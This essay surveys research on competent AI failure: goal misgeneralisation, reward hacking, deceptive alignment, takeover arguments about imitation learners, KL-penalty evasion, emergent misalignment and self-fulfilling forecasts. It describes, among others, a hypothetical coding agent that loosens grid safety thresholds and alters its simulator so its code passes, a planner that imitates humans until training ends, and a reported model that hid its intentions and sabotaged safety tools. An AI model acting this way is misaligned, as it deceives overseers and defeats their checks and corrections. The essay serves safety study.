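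The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and running to the right had earned exactly the same reward throughout training, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation, a competent failure in which a system trained on correct feedback pursues a different goal in new conditions. It differs from reward hacking because the CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct measure.

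The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so it may not have been wholly indifferent to them. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more variation helped further. This is encouraging, but a designer has a reason to move the coin only after noticing which two goals training has failed to separate.

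Even an observer who sees the failure may misjudge what the system has learned. The CoinRun agent could have learned to head for the wall or simply to run right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimated future reward during training gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

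In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to pick up the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. The agent had come to treat a resource as a goal without calculating what the resource would be good for, so a system might hoard resources even if the power-seeking theorems did not apply to it.

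A faulty reward can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward M for reaching its real goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designers mistakenly add a much smaller reward, M/20, for every step the agent spends at a useful stopping point on the way. If the wait between attempts lasts a thousand steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/1000 per step, and staying at the stopping point earns fifty times as much. A capable agent therefore stays there and never goes on to the goal.

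Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a competent failure from a breakdown. An observer compares how well a system's path is explained by pursuit of a goal and by a fixed rule that turns what the system sees into a move. The researchers generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid to represent each kind of failure. The calculated probability that a path came from a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for paths to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger settings, so nobody can yet run the same test on a modern coding agent.

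### How bad a competent failure can get

Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent capably pursuing the wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas a capability failure risks only accidents. They base the phrase on a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021).

The theorem concerns a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. It keeps improving the attributes in its objective until it approaches the best score it can get. If it settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level.

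One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four levels. None can fall below zero, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose the levels start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The system might first move to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the total to 20, the highest possible. Its own score is then 10, and it can raise that to about 14.1 by moving to 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The total then also falls to about 14.1, well below the initial 18. Anyone who saw the early improvement would have had good reason to let the system continue.

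In this example the damage stops at zero. For the outcome to become "arbitrarily bad", the theorem requires two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or is harder to produce than the last. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes the total below any given level. Human survival cannot fall below nobody left alive, but that is low enough for this argument. The theorem does not show that a real system could push survival that low.

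The theorem also does not require the robot to plan, because it holds whatever method the robot uses. A simple ranking program that engineers retrain every night on the same measure would fit the model. The danger comes from sustained optimization of a fixed, incomplete objective, so the theorem does not support the strict claim.

The theorem does assume that nobody interferes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people who can replace the objective at regular intervals can keep improving the world as long as some attributes matter more to them than others. This proof requires that the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with human reactions, and does not hinder people from adjusting its objective. If the robot can waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. A recommender has no evident way to stop its owners from changing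 the ranking, although they may be slow to see the need. Sequential planning matters to this argument because a capable agent with a long horizon may have both a reason and the means to stop people from changing its objective.

### When ignorance is safer than skill

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which competence itself is the source of danger. Its simplest example is a humanoid robot. If an untrained network controls the robot's joints, it falls over and lies there. But if the robot is superintelligent and pursues an objective produced by an untrained network, it does everything it can to bring about whatever states of the world happen to score well, and those may look nothing like the world people need.

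A more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it writes code at random, it may cause minor problems, but even writing a change that the utility's engineers accept would take considerable skill. Suppose instead that a very capable agent earns reward for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

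The example shows why skill can be dangerous, but the safety of random behaviour depends partly on how engineers connect the system. A network wired directly to the grid's switches could do damage without having to get anything past a reviewer, and incompetent errors in critical systems can cause large harms. Even the catastrophic blackout would be a large harm rather than an existential catastrophe if the country could rebuild. The paper's formal definition of catastrophe doesn't require anything worse, because it counts any performance below a threshold that lies between the value of an ignorant policy and the value produced by skilled pursuit of an arbitrary objective.

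The central theorem says how much designers must tell an agent about their preferences to keep it above that threshold. Let s be the threshold. Let u be the expected value when a capable agent pursues the best objective chosen in ignorance, plus half a standard deviation. Let a be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number of bits of information is then at least

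(1 ÷ a) × [s log₂(s ÷ u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s) ÷ (1 − u))].

The bracket grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1 ÷ a grows because knowing one good outcome helps little if the agent cannot reach it, so the designers have to supply alternatives.

How alarming the result is depends on the numbers. If s is 0.5, u is 0.001 and a is one in a million, the bracket is about 4 and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A modest collection of human judgements is larger than that, although meeting the minimum would not guarantee safety. According to the paper, the real figure is probably astronomically higher. For the coding agent, an outcome is the full future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

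That estimate depends on the assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But someone who hears that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one next week would be bad too. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters with equal value, and argues that the number of alternatives stays just as large if everything in a cluster is equally easy or hard to reach. It still allows no inference from one cluster to the next, and leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation for future work. The theorem therefore explains how great skill could turn a slightly wrong objective into a disaster, but it cannot establish whether the objectives of real systems are wrong enough for this to happen.

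The same paper proves that limited skill can be useful. Under a mild condition, some objective pursued with some restricted degree of optimisation does better than the ignorant policy, however little the designers manage to communicate. Developers already apply restrictions of this kind when they keep a language model close to its version from before reinforcement learning, or stop training early. The danger begins somewhere above the useful level of optimisation, and there is no formula for finding that point.

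### Competent failure without a sequence of decisions

So far, most of the failing systems have been agents that act step by step, but Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation covers any system that has learned a function from inputs to outputs, such as one that labels images. To meet the definition, a system's behaviour in new conditions must fail at the intended task but be consistent with some other goal. The system must also still have the capabilities that the intended task requires, meaning that engineers could quickly tune it to do the task well. It does not need to represent the other goal internally or want to pursue it.

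Their example without reinforcement learning is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well. When an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question like "What's 6?" and gave the right total after the user answered "6". It could do the arithmetic, but it acted as though it had to ask at least one question first.

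A tumour classifier could fail in the same way within a single step. Suppose every patient with a tumour at the training hospital went through one particular scanner, and the network learned to recognise the faint marks that scanner leaves. At another hospital, it would still recognise those marks very accurately but give the wrong diagnoses. Langosco and colleagues warn that skill and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, so one might also call this a plain error. On the broader definition, it is a competent failure, even though the classifier chooses no actions.

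Competent failure therefore does not by itself require sequential decisions. But the argument about "arbitrarily bad states" does not apply to the classifier. However well it sorts pictures, it cannot choose which picture comes next or move the hospital step by step toward a worse state. The harm it does depends on how many people act on its output and how soon one of them notices the failure.

An agent that makes sequential decisions can also create the unfamiliar conditions in which it fails. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it collected apples while monsters chased it. Picking up a shield earned no reward but let the agent destroy a monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a situation it had rarely encountered in training. It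 then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered the grid without monsters, and they behaved properly.

In another of their grids, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continuously, and the environment was never reset. At first the agent was too clumsy to deplete the trees, so getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it could clear nearly every tree, it earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that nothing grew back once the last tree was gone, the agent still cut down the last tree, and no later learning could undo the loss. The grid is a toy environment, but the loss was permanent, as it would be in an existential catastrophe.

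### Do failures on long tasks follow a goal?

The fear of competent failure assumes that a capable system which goes wrong will go wrong consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the error is systematic, and statisticians call it bias. If its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, the error is variance. The researchers split the total as

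error = bias² + variance,

and called the share due to variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when all error is systematic, to 1, when all of it is inconsistent.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, as well as questions such as whether they would accept disconnection. Some also worked as coding agents on 500 real software problems, with up to an hour and 250 messages for each. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question or problem.

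The coding measure shows what the numbers mean. For each problem, a set of automatic tests checks the agent's code. If the code passes a given test in a fraction p of the attempts, the formulas reduce to

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p),

so that error-incoherence for that test is simply p. A test the agent never passes scores 0, and one that it fails once in ten attempts scores 0.9. Over many tests, the measure is an average pass rate that gives most weight to the tests the agent fails most often. A high score means that the failures fall largely on things the agent can sometimes do.

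On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median for that question were more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. When the researchers used the developers' setting to make the models reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, because the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo one action to try another.

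The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks improved faster at identifying the goal than at reaching it reliably.

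Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that serve no stable goal. Their summary compares such failures to industrial accidents and gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. If they are right, persistent pursuit of an unintended goal accounts for a smaller share of the total risk, and the likelihood claim is harder to defend.

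### What critics of the measure say

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the word "incoherent" misleads, because it refers to the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not to how often the model errs. A model with a tiny variance and a far tinier bias would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake, and the randomness of those rare mistakes should not reassure anyone. RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from a tendency to do something else. The small networks in the imitation experiment missed their target because they were weak, so their failures are little evidence about capable systems with bad goals.

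The coding formulas count a test that an agent never passes as pure bias, even though the agent may simply not know how to pass it. The measure therefore cannot distinguish inability from deliberate and persistent sabotage.

A second critic, in *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, objects to the comparison of long and short attempts. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the multiple-choice answers, while a long chain could justify almost any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whoever was answering them. The correlation between length and variety would be real but would reveal little about the models. This explanation fits the coding agents less well, since they write programs instead of choosing from a list, but the researchers didn't rule it out for them either.

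In the discussion under RobertM's post, members of the research team conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing term and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and they revised the summary. One of them still defended the main inference, arguing that if a system departs from its training goal differently each time, its bad behaviour is less likely to add up across copies of the system or over long periods. In this researcher's view, a system that schemes against its developers would achieve the same unwanted result repeatedly, so its errors would count as bias. The researcher added that developers work hard to reduce the total error but make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance.

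The reply correctly describes what the measure would record if a scheming system revealed itself in the tests. But most of the tasks were quizzes and software problems with known answers, where a system has little to gain from scheming. The questions about disconnection come closer, but they elicit a model's account of what it would do rather than the behavior itself. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target and is therefore less informative about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones.

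### How much consistency a catastrophe would need

The result on length matters most for plans that take many steps. Suppose a harmful plan needs 1,000 correct steps in a row, and a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would succeed more than once in three. The total error rate differs between these two cases, but error-incoherence might be the same. Real agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes a long plan easier than this calculation assumes. The protection that inconsistency provides could therefore shrink quickly as systems improve, even if most of the remaining errors are random.

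Random errors offer more lasting protection if they affect which goal a system pursues. Ten thousand copies of an agent that all tend toward the same unintended outcome could build on one another's work. If each copy tended toward a different outcome, their efforts would often cancel out, and people would have time to react. This is the strongest argument for the optimistic reading of *The Hot Mess of AI*, but it needs evidence about systems' goals, which tests of whether code works do not provide.

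A system also does not have to be very consistent to dominate a weaker one. Hägele and colleagues include an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group considered more intelligent generally ranked lower for coherence. A commenter under RobertM's post accepts such judgements but denies that they are comforting, arguing that an emerging civilisation of orcas would be safer next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm behaved more coherently. Humans change their minds and get in one another's way, yet they have taken over most of the planet. A system can therefore be competent in the sense relevant to the strict and likelihood claims even if its behaviour is quite disordered.

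The two bodies of work agree about one kind of competent failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from the model failing to pursue its training objective and a part that comes from the objective being wrong. More capable models might eliminate the first part and the variance, but getting better at pursuing a wrong objective does not correct it. The researchers worry that the second part would come to dominate wherever developers specify objectives poorly, so they recommend more work on reward hacking. Coding agents already fail in this way on a small scale. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites recent reports of agents that modified the tests used to score them.

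An agent that alters its tests can pursue a faulty measure with some skill, but this does not show that it would resist people who tried to correct the result. Developers can usually restore the files and change the reward. To become an existential catastrophe, such a failure would have to damage something that people cannot restore, or continue after they had tried to stop it. Among these experiments, only the one on a grid where the trees did not grow back comes close to meeting either condition.

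## Systems that only imitate or predict

An imitation learner is trained to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. The most capable example is a language model trained only to predict human-written text. It can write a business plan or a program, one fragment after another, so it can do far more than an image classifier. But its training never rewards it for what happens after the text is finished. If a system this capable could not cause an existential catastrophe, the danger would lie more in training for results than in machine learning as such.

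### The argument from good imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue that more advanced imitation learners should be less likely to take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that behaved this way would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an imitation learner toward being indistinguishable from people, whereas reinforcement learning pushes an agent to be as competent as possible, whether or not the result looks human.

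In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history contains no evidence of what a person would do with that ability. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that most people stop wanting more at some point, and that someone given 10 million dollars would rather invest it than risk it for 10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted the 10 trillion without other people's consent, if they could get and keep it. He thinks imitation learners are safe because they will be weak, not because they will have human motives, so his reason for thinking them safe would no longer hold if they became strong.

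Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people want humanity to die out, so a system that imitated them could have the same aim. Cohen and Hutter's "very few" allows for such people, and a developer could deliberately avoid imitating them. Barnett's objection is harder to answer, especially since existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment. Many rulers have wanted lasting power over other people without wanting them dead, and a system that imitated one of these rulers well would be unsafe if it had the means to succeed.

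Much therefore depends on whether imitation can produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to believe that pure imitation would do this. Bengio and colleagues disagree, because developers train on almost all written text rather than one person's. A system could plan with more breadth of knowledge than any individual has, search through options much faster, and run as millions of copies that exchange information at high speed. Each copy might imitate somebody very well, but the training data contain no example of what a person would do with a million copies of themselves, so good imitation doesn't settle what the copies would do together.

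### Could a planner arise inside an imitator?

Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to answering six arguments for the opposite conclusion. They took these arguments from blog posts, a short story, a tweet and a research paper, and rewrote them as numbered steps. In most of the arguments, a part of the system starts to pursue its own goal and takes over the system's output.

The attention-director argument comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Suppose a system has to predict how a lawyer will continue a long argument. It cannot consider everything, so some part of it must decide which details to examine and which lines of thought to follow. To decide well, this part needs a goal, which here is an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach if you control all available resources, so the attention-director would recognise this and try to take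 control.

Cohen and Hutter note that the argument is most plausible for long-term goals, while accurate prediction is a short-term goal. A data centre captured next year would not help predict the lawyer's next word. But their main reply concerns what the attention-director would believe about its own choices. They compare two models it might have.

In the simple model, called Model N, a choice sets the value of a variable inside a computation. The computation produces a prediction of some accuracy and ends, and the model represents no later effects. In the complex model, Model M, the same choice changes the physical state of a computer on Earth, which could affect the outside world before the computation ends, perhaps through electrical interference with other equipment. Engineers build computers to prevent such leaks, so the effects of the attention-director's choices so far fit both models.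 The attention-director will favour Model N by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. It will then have no reason to look for a leak, and there would be no evidence for Model M until someone exploited a leak for the first time.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires something extra, even if a system that predicts people must already understand Earth in detail, including the computer it runs on. Their reason is that an agent has to compare actions it will take with actions it won't, and a complete description of Earth contains only the actions it will take. To evaluate the others, Model M needs an added rule that changes the state of one particular computer in its picture of Earth. The laws of physics don't supply that rule. Similarly, a person could know a railway's whole layout and timetable without knowing that the lever in front of them moves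 one set of its points.

This is a good reason to doubt that the attention-director would discover its own influence by accident. It is less conclusive for a very capable reasoner, which might give the complex model a little weight and act on it if the possible gain were large enough. The gain is small as long as only the current prediction counts, so the argument depends largely on the short horizon. If training scored the system over many predictions, and its early outputs changed the later questions, the effects that Model N leaves out would start to matter for accuracy.

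Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well during training to preserve a different goal, which it will pursue later. The argument for it comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). Engineers train an imitator by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to what the human actually did. One network that would do well under this training works out what a human would do and outputs that. Another contains a planner with its own goal. The planner believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training determine how its parameters will change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates humans perfectly until training ends, so that its parameters stay the same, and then acts on its goal. Both networks fit the training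 data equally well, and the planner would have the same reason to pass any safety test.

Cohen and Hutter first object that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning agents, which have a different training objective from imitators. Hubinger and colleagues also claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen. For the argument to apply to imitators, the planner must hold beliefs that training gives it no reason to form. It doesn't need to believe that its world continues after the next parameter update, or identify itself with the program that will exist then, to improve its predictions.

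Cohen and Hutter also object that training would gradually remove the planner. The deceptive network still needs a part that works out what a human would do, so that it can imitate one. During training, the planner only approves that part's answer every time. If training favours simpler networks at all, it would replace the planner with a fixed "yes". Even if it doesn't, the planner's parameters would improve accuracy more if they did something else, such as spotting exceptional cases.

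The planner could not prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly. If it rejects the human-like answer, its accuracy falls and training changes it. If it approves the answer, training still changes each parameter slightly, and a single yes-or-no choice cannot cancel changes to so many parameters at once. The objection is weaker if the same parameters serve both the planner and the part that imitates. Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to fade even then, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would get worse at music if it were then trained only on pictures. They don't consider this a "knockdown argument", because it depends on how engineers build future networks.

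Planning ability would probably survive training, since imitating people who plan requires some of it. But a separate goal that never affects the output would have no use during training. The objection is therefore a reason to expect such a goal to decay, though the goal might not be gone by the time training stopped.

The other four arguments are less relevant to existing systems:

- **Cartesian demon.** Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are generating its data and will later insert harmful errors. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose the data come directly from the kind of world those beings would be copying.
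- **Simplicity of optimality.** David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. They answer that no human in the data ever took over the world to be sure of finishing a task, and that a system able to do so could notice the difference.
- **Character destiny.** In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to treat its own output as the story of a superintelligent AI and continues it accordingly. They reply that it would write what a human author would write, and that no human author can write a plan that really works.
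- **Rational subroutine.** Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system which can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. They respond that this ability would produce plans like a human's, for the situation being simulated, and that nothing in the system would carry them out.

Some of the people criticised hold milder views than the arguments might suggest. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct. After he debated it with Cohen online in 2021, Cohen and Hutter thought he had accepted one of their main points, but later conversations left them unsure. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues argue that predictive models are the easiest kind to train without a hidden goal, because prediction is such a simple objective. They worry more that a predictor will predict the output of other, dangerous AI systems. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not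 cover this possibility, because it assumes that humans produced the behaviour being imitated.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Today's chat models don't meet the argument's conditions, because developers train them further by reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from the imitator it started as. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether this penalty preserves the imitator's safety.

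The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new policy π produces an output x with probability π(x), and the imitator β produces it with probability β(x), the divergence is the sum over all outputs of

π(x) × ln(π(x) ÷ β(x)).

If a policy always takes an action that the imitator would take one time in a thousand, its divergence from the imitator is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the imitator would never take that action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on the divergence therefore rules out any action that has zero probability under the imitator, which makes it look like a strong safeguard.

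But an imitator only approximates the people it learned from. In a situation it has never encountered, an imitator that accounts for its uncertainty gives some probability to responses no human would choose. Simple responses are especially hard to rule out, because a simple rule could explain a lot of behaviour. Reinforcement learning can find one of these responses and make it more likely. Switching to it adds to the policy's divergence from the imitator once. After that, the imitator predicts that the new pattern will continue, so continuing it adds almost nothing more.

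Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. After any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is roughly no more than the length of a short program. That program describes the reward, the event and a search for good plans. The limit doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how safe the imitated humans were. If maximum reward requires thwarting human control, a penalty on divergence may fail to prevent it. More training data helps extremely slowly. New events become more complex as data accumulates, much as a person's new experiences do with age, but fairly simple ones keep occurring.

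No real system can be this ideal imitator, so the researchers also ran a small experiment. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote a student's side of a conversation, while an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and the researchers capped its total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short exchanges left room for more replies. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for extra replies. With a cap of 10, it often said nothing but couldn't do so reliably.

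A divergence of 10 lets a policy always do what the imitator would do in about one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original model's better than the budget-20 agent's 89 per cent of the time. The resulting behaviour is only annoying, and the experiment doesn't confirm the part of the theory that links the highest rewards to simple strategies. But it shows that a system can stay statistically close to an imitator of humans without behaving like a human.

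The researchers propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. Suppose three plausible models of a human give some action probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0. An ordinary imitator that weighted them equally would give it about 0.08, while the pessimistic one gives it 0, the lowest of the three. When the lowest probabilities for all the actions add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. With high probability, any policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the humans themselves. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had already proved that if an event would be unlikely with the human acting throughout, the imitator cannot make it much more likely, and that its requests for help quickly become rarer. This turns the informal argument about good imitation into a theorem, but nobody knows how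 to compute such an imitator for a large model.

### When a little training changes the whole system

The argument from good imitation also assumes that developers know whom the system imitates. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained insecure code but didn't mention the security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so it depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

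Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded bad answers, although a reward gives the model much less information than a written example.

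Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found patterns associated with particular kinds of character, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some models trained to reason before answering. On this account, the model had already learned from human writing how villains talk, and fine-tuning made it more likely to talk that way in its own answers. Training on about 200 good examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

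Emergent misalignment has appeared across models, but unevenly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers in 27 to 35 per cent of cases after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains everything the model does.

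Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether ordinary human writing could cause the effect. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns. Many of these documents were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on them, even after reformatting them as questions and answers, produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and nearly a third of all answers in that case were incoherent. When another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, fine-tuning on those produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers, with only 5 per cent of answers incoherent. Similar material based on randomly chosen documents had a smaller effect, so the content mattered as well as the form.

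This finding is partly reassuring about imitation, since the human-written material didn't reliably make the models malicious. But Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference came from the question-and-answer format or from the phrasing of machine-written text. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from human-written data, though only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Developers now also train on a lot of machine-written text, so a safeguard that depends on human authorship would cover few current systems.

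Emergent misalignment weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument in practice more than in principle. The misaligned models still behave like someone a human might imitate or invent, and they produce threats and bad advice rather than workable plans for taking over the world, so Cohen and Hutter's reply to Branwen's story applies to them. But a few thousand examples on one subject can change which character a model imitates on every subject, and the developer may not notice if the examples look harmless. If the model also has abilities beyond those of human authors, whether from reinforcement learning or from running as many fast copies, the reply no longer applies. The tests are also weak evidence about pure imitators, because all these models had further training before the experiments. Even the version of GPT-4o without safety training had learned through reinforcement learning to answer every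 query.

Reinforcement learning can produce similar behaviour even when nobody directly rewards bad advice. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an Anthropic paper of November 2025 describes a model that, after training on real coding tasks, began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools. Wang and colleagues had found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on coding tasks, but more deception and sabotage of oversight. In both cases, systems trained for results failed while acting competently, which fits Cohen and Hutter's view that the serious danger comes from such systems.

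### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can predict something other than human behaviour in text, such as the weather or the price of wheat. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover such a system, because an accurate forecast need not resemble anything a human would do. Public forecasts often change what they describe. For example, a traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it. This matters because the system's safety seems to rest on the idea that a forecaster describes the world without trying to change it.

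Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the subject and worked out its basic mathematics in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but in performative prediction the source depends on the model in use. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that appear once it is in use. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model fits the data from its own use better than it does. Retraining on those data need not change a stable model, but using a different model might have produced data that were easier to predict.

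Suppose that a widely trusted system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this week. If it announces 50 per cent, some depositors get nervous and the true probability becomes 50 per cent. If it announces 95 per cent, so many people rush to withdraw their money that the true probability becomes 95 per cent. Both forecasts are honest and accurate. Engineers commonly score forecasts by log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so a lower loss is better. The expected losses are

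50 per cent: −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69

95 per cent: −(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

A system that selects forecasts by expected score will choose a forecast that makes a bank run almost certain over one that leaves it a coin toss, because the near-certain outcome is easier to predict. The system doesn't need a goal of harming banks. Giving it a short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the run can happen within a single step.

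Selecting by score can also make a forecast inaccurate. Suppose that for another bank, the true probability of a run is 20 per cent plus 0.6 times the published probability. Only a forecast of 50 per cent matches the true probability, and its expected loss is 0.69. If the system publishes 83 per cent, the true probability is only about 70 per cent, but the expected loss falls to 0.67. This is because publishing the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the exaggeration raises it.

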